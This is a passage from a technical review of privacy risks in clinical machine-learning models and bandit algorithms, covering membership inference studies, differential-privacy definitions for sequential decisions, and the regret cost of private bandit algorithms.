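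The risk was highest for small groups. Knolle and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 1% of records in each dataset with the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, records from Black patients were 31% more common in this top 1%, records from cancer patients 18% more common, and records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, 126% more common. Among the mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models were trained to predict only breast density. Group size explains part of this pattern, but its correlation with risk was only weak to moderate.

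### How far to trust the scores

The scores are probably somewhat too high. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that training many models on random halves of one dataset makes the models too alike. Any two share about half their patients, whereas models from different hospitals would share none. As a result, the confidence values vary too little, and the two bell curves look easier to tell apart than they would be in reality.

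Jälkö and colleagues' simplest correction for random halves multiplies the number inside Φ by √0.5, or about 0.71. This turns a score of 0.99 into 0.95, and 0.95 into 0.88. They did not reanalyse the medical datasets, and the simple correction overcorrected on one of the two datasets where they compared corrections. Applying it equally to every patient would reduce the number of near-perfect scores but not change the order of patients. They agree that averages can hide the most vulnerable people.

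Chance is unlikely to explain the highest scores. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) repeated the 200-model test on chest X-rays and then shuffled the labels showing which patients each model had trained on. After the shuffle, only 1% of patients scored above about 0.61.

Askari and Golnari's results also cast doubt on the suggestion by Knolle and colleagues that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Askari and Golnari kept a pretrained image model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it. With a linear classifier, the attack scored 0.69 overall on CheXpert and at least 0.9 on 1.4% of patients. With a small neural network, these figures rose to 0.91 and 60%, but diagnosis was no better. The image model's pretraining data included CheXpert, so these figures may overstate the risk for models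 not pretrained on it. At least in this setting, much of the leak came from model capacity that did not improve diagnosis.

They also removed information about sex, race and age from the classifier's image data, but the leak stayed the same. Unusual patients' greater exposure was therefore not caused by the images revealing their demographic group.

In tests by Knolle and colleagues, differential privacy reduced the risk, and a smaller ε reduced it further. For pure ε-DP, an attack's highest possible AUC is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 0.73 at ε = 1. Their training method uses the (ε, δ) version, which has its own limit, and the attack AUC for some patients exceeded that limit at ε = 1. The guarantee still held because it covered single records, and these patients could have several. By group privacy, someone with three X-rays has an effective ε of 3, which raises the limit for pure DP to 0.95. Fully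 protecting patients therefore requires a guarantee for each patient rather than each record. According to Physics World (2026), hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such tools.

Bandit algorithms are only loosely comparable to these medical models. A trial of two treatments may learn little more than two success rates, so it has no spare capacity to memorise an unusual patient. A trial should also protect the patient's outcome rather than their participation, which people may already know about. A recommender that uses a large neural network to process context is closer to the medical models. The warning about averages still applies to trials, since under Thompson sampling the first patient can be far more exposed than the last.

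### What the attacker gains

One objection is that an attacker who holds a patient's X-ray already knows the important things about that patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health at MIT, makes this point in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*. She sees very little risk of harm if an attacker needs a dozen dated laboratory results to extract anything, and asks, "why would I need to attack a large foundation model for more?"

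*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker would need to know about a patient. The researchers studied EHRMamba2, a model that reads the start of a patient's coded hospital record and generates a continuation. They gave it different amounts of the record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and generated many continuations. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

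With only basic facts such as age, the model flagged nobody. With the first 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition, and 72% of these flags were correct. It still missed almost nine in ten patients with such a diagnosis.

Correct flags do not prove that the model has memorized anyone's record, since a good doctor would also guess better after seeing 50 codes. In one case, the record contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which is a reasonable medical inference. For a 48-year-old patient whose record contained little besides a history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which is harder to explain as medical inference. To separate memorization from medical knowledge, Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest changing personal details such as age. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the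 model may have memorized that patient's record.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also ran a membership test on 10,000 records and found no significant difference between records inside and outside the training data, even when the test used long stretches of each record. However, the test compared whole groups, which can miss a few highly exposed patients. They recommend testing individuals as well.

Other clinical models have leaked more. *De-identification is not enough* attacked a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. Its training notes had no names or other direct identifiers, yet a membership attack reached an AUC of 0.79. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) found more leakage when the attacker averaged over all of a patient's records instead of judging each one separately.

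Learning that a person's data was used to train a model can be valuable even to someone who already holds that person's medical data. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. An employer may see no sign of cancer in an applicant's blood results, but if the employer discovers that the applicant's data helped train the model, it can infer that the applicant has had cancer. If the training data came from the general population, the same discovery might reveal almost nothing.

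The attacker does not always need the full record. In the emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The same was true for some heart patients when the attacker had only one of the twelve signals in an electrocardiogram. Partial records are not hard to obtain. MIT News reports that the US health department recorded 747 breaches in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people.

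Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using only one other public model for comparison and training none themselves. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. These modest figures come closest to what an outsider could achieve today. They may partly reflect differences between hospitals, because the patients inside and outside each training set came from different ones.

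Ghassemi's objection applies differently to an adaptive trial, where the attacker needs only the patient's place in the sequence, not their medical record. But the largest leaks require the attacker to know every other patient's outcome, and anyone who knows those probably has access to the trial database and could look up the remaining one.

### Attacks on reinforcement learning

Bandit algorithms belong to a broader family called reinforcement learning, whose programs also learn from rewards but can take actions that change the situation they face next. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on programs that control simulated robots. Each item of training data was a trajectory, a record of the robot's successive positions, actions and rewards. The attacker could watch how the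 trained program behaved but not look inside it.

The attacker first trains a shadow model on known trajectories, using the same training procedure as the target. The attacker then pairs the shadow model's behaviour with trajectories that were used to train it and with others that were not, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair. Finally, the attacker uses the classifier to judge whether particular trajectories were used to train the target.

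In three robot tasks, the attack was more than 84% accurate on single trajectories and more than 97% accurate on groups of them. Shuffling the steps within each trajectory made it less accurate, so the attack relies partly on their order. The program also leaked more as it earned more reward during training.

Gomrokchi and colleagues show that a trained program's behaviour alone can reveal its training data, which is also the central worry about bandit algorithms. But one trajectory can contain hundreds of linked steps, while a patient in a simple trial contributes one treatment and one outcome. The program also learned from a fixed dataset and then stopped, so the attacker had no sequence of early choices to study. The group result may be more relevant to a person with a long browsing history, or to a clinic that contributes many patients, than to a single trial participant.

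### Evidence from bandit algorithms themselves

None of these experiments attacked a bandit algorithm in commercial use or the allocation sequence of a real adaptive trial. The model-inversion attack on warfarin dosing, which predicted patients' genetic markers, targeted a fixed dosing model. Hannun and colleagues ran a membership test on a contextual bandit algorithm, but one they had designed. Research on the inverse bandit problem is closer in method, but it recovers facts about the arms rather than about individual people.

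The case for privacy in bandit algorithms therefore rests largely on worst-case proofs and analogies with other systems. The proofs are sound, but they show only that a serious leak can happen, not how often a realistic observer would learn something new.

Calculations on real trials can narrow this gap. In the 1985 ECMO trial, with the one-ball urn as its rule, suppose an observer knows the order of treatments but none of the twelve outcomes, and starts by giving every infant an even chance of survival. Averaging over all possible outcomes, the observer should become 90% sure that the infant on conventional treatment died and 80% sure that the first infant survived, and both conclusions are correct. An observer can learn a good deal from a short sequence without knowing the other patients' outcomes.

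Even this example exaggerates how much the allocation sequence adds to the published results. Only one infant received conventional treatment, so that group's published survival rate of 0% already reveals that the infant died. A fairer test would use a larger response-adaptive trial whose individual outcomes are available to researchers. They could hide the outcomes, try to reconstruct them from the protocol and the allocation sequence, and count how many more they get right than someone who knows only each treatment's published success rate.

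## What a privacy guarantee means for a sequence of decisions

Differential privacy limits in advance what any run of an algorithm could reveal, whereas a reconstruction test would measure what one trial revealed. To define the guarantee, the designer has to decide what counts as one person's record, what an observer sees, and whether the observer can interfere during the run. These choices are obvious for a survey, but a bandit algorithm creates its own data as it runs, and researchers have chosen differently. Two bandit algorithms can therefore both have ε = 1 and protect different things.

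### What counts as one record

The simplest definition treats the list of observed rewards as the dataset. In a trial of six patients it might be 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means that the patient recovered. Neighbouring lists differ in one entry, and any given allocation sequence must be almost equally likely under both. Azize and Basu call this View DP.

In the blog post *Differential privacy for bandits and RL*, Xingyu Zhou raises two objections to defining neighbouring lists as lists that differ in one observed reward. First, a person may also want to hide how they would have responded to the other arms, and the fact that they took part. Second, two neighbouring lists may not describe two trials that could both happen. Suppose patient 2 recovered on treatment A, so the algorithm gave A to patient 3, who also recovered. If patient 2 had not recovered, patient 3 might have received B. The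 neighbouring list still shows a recovery for patient 3, but that recovery happened on A, and nobody knows how patient 3 would have responded to B.

Zhou's solution is to treat each person as a record, a table row that gives their outcome on every arm, such as "recovers on A, does not recover on B". The algorithm reads only the cell for the arm it chose. If a change to patient 2's row leads the algorithm to give patient 3 B, patient 3's row doesn't need to change, because it already contains the outcome on B. Azize and Basu call the resulting privacy definition Table DP.

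Basu, Dimitrakakis and Tossou (2019), in *Privacy in Multi-armed Bandits*, also prefer the table, because nobody knows beforehand which cell the algorithm will read. In their example, a doctor chooses between diagnostic tests, each for a different disease marker. All the markers need protection, whichever test the doctor orders.

The two definitions are equivalent for pure ε-DP, with the same ε. The probability of one exact allocation sequence depends on only one cell of the table per patient, so the table reduces to a list for that sequence. A bound that holds for every sequence also holds for any set of sequences.

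This no longer works once the guarantee includes a δ, as a trial with two patients shows. A coin toss decides whether patient 1 gets treatment A or B. If patient 1 recovers on A or fails to recover on B, patient 2 gets A with 1% probability and B with 99% probability. Otherwise, patient 2 always gets B.

- In a list, patient 1 has one fixed outcome. "Recovered" can trigger the exception only if the coin gave A, and "not recovered" only if it gave B, so the chance of a leak is 0.5% either way.
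- In a table, patient 1 may be someone who recovers on A but not on B. This person risks the exception however the coin lands, so the chance is 1%. For someone with the opposite responses it is zero.

With ε = 0.02, this trial satisfies View DP with δ = 0.5% but needs δ = 1% for Table DP. Azize and Basu also proved that Table DP can require a larger δ, using a three-patient example in which they checked every possible set of allocation sequences. Their general rule for converting View DP into Table DP multiplies δ by the number of possible sequences, which is about a million for 20 patients and two treatments. They did not determine how much of that increase is necessary.

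Most published algorithms avoid the problem. Zhou points out that the usual proofs analyze the run one choice at a time, with the earlier choices held fixed, so changing a patient affects the calculation only through that patient's own outcome. These proofs therefore also establish the stronger guarantee. Azize and Basu reach the same conclusion for two common designs. An algorithm proved private in another way would need checking.

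*A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) protects a different record, the intended arm, which is the one a website would have shown a visitor if it had ignored privacy. The site hides the intended arm by showing some visitors a random one. If it replaces its choice between two arms with a coin toss for a fifth of visitors, each visitor sees the intended arm 90% of the time and the other arm 10% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, so ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. This ε applies to a change in one visitor's intended arm with all the others held fixed. Clicks get much weaker protection, because a single click can change the intended arm for thousands of later visitors.

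Basu and colleagues also define environment privacy, which hides the average rewards of the arms. Hiding them would defeat the purpose of a clinical trial, which is to estimate those averages. It makes more sense when an algorithm chooses advertisements for one person, because the averages then reflect that person's tastes.

### What the observer sees and does

A guarantee can cover the whole allocation sequence or only the next choice, which Basu and colleagues call instantaneous DP. Instantaneous DP limits how much one person's data can change the probability of each choice, given all the choices before it. An algorithm with an instantaneous ε of 0.1 may have an ε of 10 for the whole sequence after 100 patients, which is almost no privacy protection. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, patient 1's outcome changed the probability of each later choice by a factor of at most 2, but over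 99 patients these factors multiplied to 100.

Conversely, an algorithm that is ε-DP for the whole sequence is instantaneously 2ε-DP. The probability of the next choice given the earlier ones is the ratio of two sequence probabilities, each of which can change by at most a factor of e^ε.

The observer may also see when the algorithm changes its behaviour. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) studies an algorithm that switches to exploration when the data so far leave too much uncertainty. The timing of these switches depends on people's data and could reveal something about them, so the privacy proof has to cover the timing as well as the choices.

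View DP and Table DP both assume that the data are fixed before the run. An attacker with fake accounts can instead look at the recommendations before deciding what to click. Under pure ε-DP, this gives the attacker no advantage. Any exact sequence of recommendations determines the attacker's clicks, so the bound on that sequence still applies. Under (ε, δ)-DP, this argument fails for the same reason as before.

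Azize and Basu therefore propose Interactive DP. At each step the algorithm recommends an arm, and an adversary who has seen all the recommendations so far may replace it with another. The algorithm then observes the reward for the replacement. Whatever the adversary does, changing one person's row must barely change the probabilities of the recommendations. This also covers people who don't follow a recommendation, such as a patient who was assigned A but takes B. The adversary can choose which cell of the table the algorithm reads but cannot make up a reward. Azize and Basu do not know whether being able to make up rewards would let the adversary learn more.

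### Why ordinary DP fails for personalised choices

Ordinary differential privacy can protect patients' outcomes in a trial that publishes every treatment, because an outcome affects only later patients' treatments. A patient's context is harder to protect this way because the algorithm uses it to choose that patient's own treatment.

Suppose patients with genotype 1 need treatment A and patients with genotype 2 need treatment B. The doctors already know this, so there is nothing left to learn. Let s be the probability that a patient gets the right treatment, and assume that it is the same for both genotypes. A patient with genotype 1 gets A with probability s. If that patient had genotype 2 instead, the probability of A would be 1 − s. If the genotype is part of the protected record, ε-DP requires

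s ≤ e^ε · (1 − s), and therefore s ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

If the two genotypes are equally common, no rule can give the right treatment to more than 73% of patients on average at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Giving A to all patients would treat everyone with genotype 1 correctly, but everyone with genotype 2 would get the wrong treatment.

These percentages equal the highest levels that a 50% suspicion can reach at each ε, because in this example a correct treatment reveals the genotype. A trial that treats 73% of patients correctly therefore also lets an observer guess 73% of the genotypes correctly.

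At ε = 1, a trial with 1,000 patients, half of each genotype, gives at least 269 of them the wrong treatment on average. With 10,000 patients, the average is at least 2,689. A good bandit algorithm normally makes mistakes less often as it learns, but here they continue at the same rate, so regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, proved this for a problem with two arms and two contexts, in which a different arm is better in each context. A coin toss decides each context, and a wrong choice costs 2 units of reward. For any ε below ln 2 (about 0.69) and δ below 0.25, the regret after n rounds is at least n/4. The genotype calculation shows that, for pure DP, regret is linear at every ε, not only below ln 2. Linear regret can still mean a small loss. At ε = 5, only about 7 patients in 1,000 have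 to get the wrong treatment, but an observer could then be 99.3% sure of a patient's genotype.

The limit does not apply if the context is public, because neighbouring datasets then differ only in the reward. Azize and Basu assume this for their contextual algorithm and suggest that a trial could use patients' public features. An age group might be public, but a genotype or a medical history would not be.

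The linear-regret result does not apply to *AdaPrivate-TS* (Riyazat and Ukwatta, 2026), a private version of Thompson sampling for recommendations, because the algorithm treats the features used to choose an item as public. Riyazat and Ukwatta give a different reason, that the result requires adversarial contexts and joint DP. But Shariff and Sheffet's proof uses random contexts, and they adopt joint DP to get around the result.

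### Joint differential privacy

Shariff and Sheffet's solution is to leave each person's own recommendation out of what the observer sees. Let D and D′ differ only in the context and reward of person t. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every t and every set O of possible choices for the other people,

Pr[choices for everyone except t are in O, given D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[the same, given D′] + δ.

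In the genotype example, every patient can now get the right treatment, because changing one patient's genotype changes only that patient's treatment. When the algorithm still has to learn which treatment suits which genotype, it can learn from noisy totals of past data and then use the current patient's exact genotype to choose a treatment. The extra regret can be small. *Beyond Covariance Matrix* (2025) describes joint privacy as almost "for free" in the linear models it studies.

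The guarantee holds even if the other people work together. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, if the other 999 patients in a trial compare their treatments, a 50% suspicion about the remaining patient can rise to at most 73%. This limit applies to their combined information, so it does not rise with the number of colluders.

To protect a patient from others who pool what they know, a privacy guarantee must cover the treatments of everyone else, both earlier and later. Shariff and Sheffet's formal definition covers only the people who come after person t. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two treatments patient 1 gets, and patient 3 gets the same treatment as patient 1 if patient 2 recovered and the other treatment if not. Patient 3's treatment looks random on its own, so this scheme meets the definition, but patients 1 and 3 can work out patient 2's outcome by comparing their treatments. *Shuffle Private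 Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2022) uses the version that covers everyone else, which rules this out. Shariff and Sheffet's own algorithm is also safe from this problem, since it learns only from noisy totals.

Joint DP gives no protection to someone's context if the observer sees that person's own treatment. Chowdhury and Zhou note that it protects a user against the others "so long as she does not herself reveal the action suggested to her". In the genotype example, anyone who sees the prescription, such as a pharmacist, insurer or relative, knows the genotype for certain, whatever the value of ε. If one of them tells other patients, joint DP no longer limits what the group can learn about the genotype. Seeing the treatment does not remove the protection for the patient's outcome in an algorithm like Shariff and Sheffet's, because the outcome affects later choices only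 through the noisy totals.

Joint DP therefore suits a shopping site whose users see only their own pages, as long as something else, such as encryption, keeps those pages private.

### Who sees the raw data

All the guarantees so far are forms of global DP, in which the website or trial team sees everyone's true data and limits what others can learn. Under local DP, even the website or trial team receives only randomised data.

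Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Local Differential Privacy*, randomise each reward on the user's own device. When the true reward is 0 or 1, the device sends the true value with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite value otherwise. At ε = 1, 73% of the reports are true. If treatment A cures 60% of patients and B cures 40%, the reports show recovery rates of 54.6% and 45.4% on average. A still leads, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 9, so the algorithm needs more patients to detect it.

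Ren and colleagues give the example of a shopping site that recommends products based on past purchases. Someone who buys a lot of heart medicine probably has a heart condition and may not want the site to know. Users cannot rely on a trusted third party to hold their purchase data, because the data are commercially valuable and the site is unlikely to hand them over. The paper's other example, a trial in which patients hide the true effects of a treatment from the experimenter, is less convincing because doctors usually need to know whether a treatment has harmed their patient.

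Local DP also has the genotype problem if a central server chooses the treatment. At ε = 1 the server receives the correct genotype at most 73% of the time, so at most 73% of patients get the right treatment. The local version of the algorithm that Chowdhury and Zhou describe avoids this by sending the current model to the user's phone, which chooses using the true context and sends back only randomised data. This works for a news article or an exercise plan in an app, but not for a prescription drug, because somebody has to dispense it.

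The shuffle model lies between global and local DP. Each device adds some noise to its report and sends it to a shuffler, which collects a batch of reports and passes them to the server in random order. Users have to trust the shuffler to mix the reports, but not the server. Chowdhury and Zhou illustrate the model with a health app that recommends treatment plans and updates its central model about once a month.

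Suppose 100 patients send reports that are each true 73% of the time, and the server's operator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them, Anna, recovered. If the operator can tell which report is Anna's and it reads "recovered", that estimate rises to 73%. If a shuffler mixes the reports first, the operator learns only how many of them read "recovered". Anna's true outcome changes the expected number by 0.46, while random noise gives the number a standard deviation of about 4.4. Even if the operator knows the true outcomes of the other 99 patients, the estimate for Anna will usually stay between 45% and 55%. A very unusual total would reveal more, which is why shuffle guarantees normally include a δ.

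Shuffling many people's data together provides part of the protection, so each device can add less noise. In one of Chowdhury and Zhou's designs, the noise falls by a factor of about √B for a batch of B people, so a batch of 100 needs about a tenth as much. If the shuffler and the server collude, only the weaker protection from each device's own noise remains.

*Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar method with both joint and local guarantees. Chowdhury and Zhou believe its proof has a gap, because the method uses noisy data to decide when to update the model and the proof relies on a step that can fail when the data is noisy.

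### One interaction or one person

Most of these definitions assume that each person appears only once. Event-level DP protects a single interaction, such as one click, while user-level DP protects everything one person contributes.

On the news site described earlier, ε = 0.1 per click becomes ε = 5 for a reader with 50 clicks. If Anna is that reader, an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that she clicked on a particular article can become at most 52% sure. But if the observer wants to know whether she has bipolar disorder, and all 50 clicks would have been different if she did not, a 50% suspicion can rise to 99.3%, even though the site can truthfully advertise ε = 0.1 in both cases.

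The δ grows much faster. Chowdhury and Zhou give the standard conversion for a person with k interactions: ε becomes kε, and δ becomes

k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ.

For Anna, δ is multiplied by about 6,700. A δ of one in a million becomes 0.7%, which is far too high for a site with many users. Chowdhury and Zhou avoid this by designing the algorithm for user-level privacy from the start. If nobody contributes more than 50 interactions, they can keep the original ε and δ for the whole person by making the noise 50 times as large. The site then has to enforce the limit, for example by not learning from anyone's clicks after the fiftieth. Their user-level version of joint DP also removes all of Anna's recommendations from what the observer sees, instead of only one.

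Riyazat and Ukwatta chose event-level DP for their recommender and say it is appropriate when users contribute few interactions. Film ratings don't fit that condition well. At ε = 0.5 per rating, someone who rates 20 films has a total ε of 10. *Federated Linear Contextual Bandits with User-level Differential Privacy* (2023) instead defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one participant's data throughout the run.

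In a trial where every patient receives one treatment and has one outcome, event-level and user-level DP are the same. They differ when doctors adjust a patient's dose at several visits, when an app follows someone for months, or when someone joins more than one trial.

### Matching the guarantee to the use

| Guarantee | Suitable recommender | Suitable trial |
|---|---|---|
| Global DP for rewards | Everyone may see all the recommendations, and any contexts are public | The sponsor publishes every treatment but keeps the outcomes secret |
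| Interactive DP | Attackers may use fake accounts and react to what they see | Some patients may not take the treatment they were assigned |
| Joint DP | Each user sees only their own personalised page | Treatment depends on private data, and each patient's treatment stays confidential |
| Local DP | Users do not trust the site with their clicks | Patients report outcomes through an app, and no doctor needs the individual answers |
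| Shuffle DP | Many users trust an independent shuffler but not the site | A health app collects outcomes in large batches |
| User-level DP, combined with any of the above | People return many times | Patients have repeated visits or doses |

None of these guarantees fits a trial that chooses treatments by genotype and also publishes each patient's treatment. Ordinary DP would force the trial to give many patients the wrong treatment, and joint DP does not protect a patient's own entry in the published list. The sponsor would have to keep individual treatments confidential and publish only noisy totals for each genotype.

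## How private bandit algorithms work and what privacy costs

Almost every private bandit algorithm relies mainly on noisy totals. A UCB rule uses people's rewards only to calculate each arm's average, so the post-processing property means it is enough to protect the averages. Protecting them is difficult because an ordinary UCB rule recalculates an average after every person, and each person's reward stays in that arm's average for the rest of the run.

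### Noise on every average

Suppose a trial gives one treatment to 1,000 patients, recalculates the recovery rate after each one, and adds fresh Laplace noise every time. The first patient's outcome enters all 1,000 averages. If the ε values of the averages are simply added, keeping the total at ε = 1 leaves only ε = 0.001 for each. One patient can change the final average by 1/1,000, so its noise needs a scale of (1/1,000)/0.001 = 1, which is as large as the whole range of possible recovery rates.

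Allowing a small δ reduces the error, but with δ = 1/100,000 the final average is still off by about 0.16, more than ten times the error that comes from having only 1,000 patients. Azize and Basu make the general point that with K arms and T choices, the rule calculates KT averages, and splitting the privacy budget among them adds so much noise that regret might grow in proportion to T.

The trial could instead add noise to each outcome once, when it arrives, and then total the noisy outcomes as often as needed. This avoids splitting the privacy budget, but the noise in the total grows with each patient. At ε = 1, the noise gives the total after 1,000 patients a standard error of about 45. That is a standard error of 0.045 in the average, compared with only 0.016 from sampling.

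### Running totals from a binary tree

In 2010 two groups (Chan, Shi and Song, and Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum) published a compromise between these extremes. With eight patients, for example, a program adds up the outcomes in blocks: eight blocks of one patient, four of two, two of four, and one of all eight. The blocks form a binary tree, with single patients as the leaves. The program adds noise to each block's sum once, when the block is complete. To find the total after seven patients, it adds the noisy sums for patients 1–4, 5–6 and 7. Patient 3's outcome enters only four sums, those for patient 3, patients 3–4, patients 1–4 and patients 1–8.

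With 1,024 rounds there are 11 block sizes, so each reward enters at most 11 partial sums. The privacy budget is therefore split 11 ways instead of 1,024, and each sum gets noise of scale 11/ε. The total after 1,000 rounds combines six blocks (512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8) and has a standard error of about 38 at ε = 1, only slightly better than the 45 from adding noise to every outcome. The tree's advantage is larger in longer runs. After a million rounds its standard error is 79, compared with 1,414 for noise on every outcome, because the number of block sizes has risen only from 11 to 21.

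In 2015 Mishra and Thakurta gave each arm its own tree and used a UCB rule to choose arms based on the noisy averages. Tossou and Dimitrakakis then removed the need to know the length of the run in advance. Whenever an arm's count reaches a power of two, their version publishes a noisy total and starts a new tree. They also raised each arm's score to allow for the tree's noise, so that an unlucky draw would not make the algorithm abandon a good arm.

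After 1,000 rounds at ε = 1, an arm with 500 results gets the ordinary UCB bonus of 0.17 plus a noise allowance of more than 1, although rewards only range from 0 to 1. At this stage, the allowance largely determines which arm the algorithm chooses next.

Another algorithm in the same paper recalculates each average only occasionally. The gap between updates can reach about 250 tries of an arm for an overall ε of 1 and a δ of about 1 in 22,000, and about 21,600 tries for an overall ε of 0.1. In simulations with 100,000 choices, this algorithm had much lower regret than the tree-based ones, so private algorithms apparently did not need frequent updates.

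Sajed and Sheffet's *An Optimal Private Stochastic-MAB Algorithm Based on an Optimal Private Stopping Rule* (2019) explains why the tree wastes some of the privacy budget. The noise in every block must grow with the number of block sizes, so over long runs the extra regret grows faster than K·ln(T)/ε. Their algorithm works in episodes. In each one, it tries all the remaining arms equally often, computes noisy averages from that episode's data alone, and drops the arms that are clearly worse. It then starts again with new data. It needs the value of T in advance.

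### Episodes that use each reward once

Azize and Basu turned the episode idea into a recipe for UCB rules that works for runs of any length:

1. Try each arm once.
2. Score every arm from its latest noisy average and choose the arm with the highest score.
3. Use that arm for as many people as it has already had, so that its count doubles.
4. Average the rewards of those people only, add Laplace noise of scale 1/(number of people × ε), and return to step 2.

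Suppose treatment A has had 32 patients and has the highest score. The next 32 patients all receive A, and 20 of them recover, so the average outcome is 0.625. At ε = 1, the noise added to this average has a scale of about 0.03, so the algorithm might record 0.65. It never uses the outcomes of the first 32 patients again. If A has the highest score again, the following episode has 64 patients.

The outcome of the 40th patient on A enters only one average. Changing that outcome moves the average by 1/32, and the noise hides a change of this size at the full ε. Every later decision, including when to switch treatments, depends only on noisy averages and so reveals nothing more about that outcome. The privacy budget therefore never has to be split among the averages, however long the run. A million choices between two arms need at most about 40 noisy averages, and each can use the full ε.

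With N for the number of times an arm has had a turn, the score is

noisy average + √(α·ln t / N) + 2α·ln t / (εN),

where α is a constant slightly above 3 and the last term allows for the noise. In the earlier example (1,000 rounds, 500 results, ε = 1), that term is 0.09, compared with more than 1 for the tree.

The method has two drawbacks besides the noise. It uses only the latest episode, which contains half of an arm's results, so the sampling error is about 1.4 times larger. The algorithm also cannot react during an episode. If the first ten of 64 patients do badly on A, the other 54 still receive it. A safety committee could step in, but the privacy proof would not cover a decision based on the raw outcomes.

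Azize and Basu simulated ten million choices among five arms with success rates from 25% to 75%, at ε = 1. Two versions of their method had about a tenth as much regret as either the tree-based algorithm or Sajed and Sheffet's elimination algorithm.

### How many people make the noise negligible

An average of n yes-or-no rewards with a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 0.5/√n. A single draw of Laplace noise adds an error of about 1.41/(nε). The noise shrinks faster as n grows, and the two are equal when

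0.5/√n = 1.41/(nε), or n = 8/ε².

That is 8 people at ε = 1 and 800 at ε = 0.1.

| People in the average | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 800 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00014 | 0.0014 |

A news site reaches 800 visitors quickly, but many trials never have 800 patients on one treatment. When rewards are rare, it takes more people for the privacy noise to fall to the level of the sampling error, because the sampling error is smaller and the noise is the same for any reward rate. For a click rate of 5%, the two errors are equal at about 42/ε² visitors, or 4,200 at ε = 0.1.

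This calculation also shows that privacy slows a bandit algorithm most, in relative terms, when the options differ widely. If two articles differ by only one percentage point, the algorithm must show each of them to thousands of visitors just to overcome sampling error, and by then the privacy noise matters little. If two treatments cure 90% and 30% of patients, a dozen patients on each would normally be enough to suggest which is better, but at ε = 0.1 the noise hides even a difference that large.

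### The least that privacy can cost

Better algorithms cannot remove this cost entirely. Suppose A cures 60% of patients and B cures 40%, and an algorithm gives B to only t patients before it settles on A. Changing the outcomes of about 0.2t of those patients would make B look as good as A. By group privacy, this can change the probability of the algorithm's behaviour by a factor of at most e^(0.2tε). If t is too small, the algorithm would therefore also settle on A too often in a world where B is slightly better, and its regret there would be high. To keep that probability down to about 1/T, it needs

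0.2tε ≥ ln T, or t ≥ ln T / (0.2ε).

With a million patients and ε = 0.1, that is about 690 patients on the worse treatment.

Shariff and Sheffet proved a version of this argument in 2018, with looser constants. Each patient given B reduces recoveries by 0.2 on average, so the gap cancels out and the regret is of order ln(T)/ε for each inferior arm. Without privacy, the minimum regret is of order ln(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between that arm and the best one. A private algorithm's minimum regret is of the order of the larger of these two terms, so it depends on ε in the high-privacy regime and on the gap in the low-privacy regime.

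The lower bound applies to pure ε-DP. The algorithm by Tossou and Dimitrakakis that only occasionally updates its averages adds regret of about 1/ε, which does not grow with T, but it guarantees only (ε, δ)-DP.

Azize and Basu extended the floor to rewards of any kind and also proved one for the worst possible set of arms. For that worst case, the regret of any ε-DP algorithm is at least the larger of

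√(T(K − 1))/27 and (K − 1)/(131ε).

For a million choices among 100 arms, they conclude that privacy makes the problem no harder once ε is at least 0.05. The published threshold has an inverted fraction, and their own formulas put it at about 0.002. At ε = 0.05, the non-private term in the lower bound is about 369 and the privacy term is about 15. Even the corrected threshold compares only lower bounds. The worst-case regret they prove for their algorithms has a privacy term of order K·ln(T)/ε, which is larger than the one in the lower bound by a factor of ln T.

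### The exact floor for yes-or-no rewards

The 2022 bounds matched the best algorithms only up to unknown constants. For rewards that are 0 or 1, Azize, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy*, closed this gap. In a long run, the number of people who must receive an arm with success rate μ, when the best arm has rate μ*, is at least ln(T)/d, where d is the smallest value of

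ε(z − μ) + kl(z, μ*)

for any z between μ and μ*. The function kl(z, μ*) = z·ln(z/μ*) + (1 − z)·ln((1 − z)/(1 − μ*)) measures how easily data can tell two success rates apart.

The formula describes the easiest way to confuse the worse arm with the best one. Privacy hides the part of the difference from μ to z, and chance hides the rest, from z to μ*. Earlier proofs covered either privacy or chance alone, but combining them always makes the arms at least as easy to confuse.

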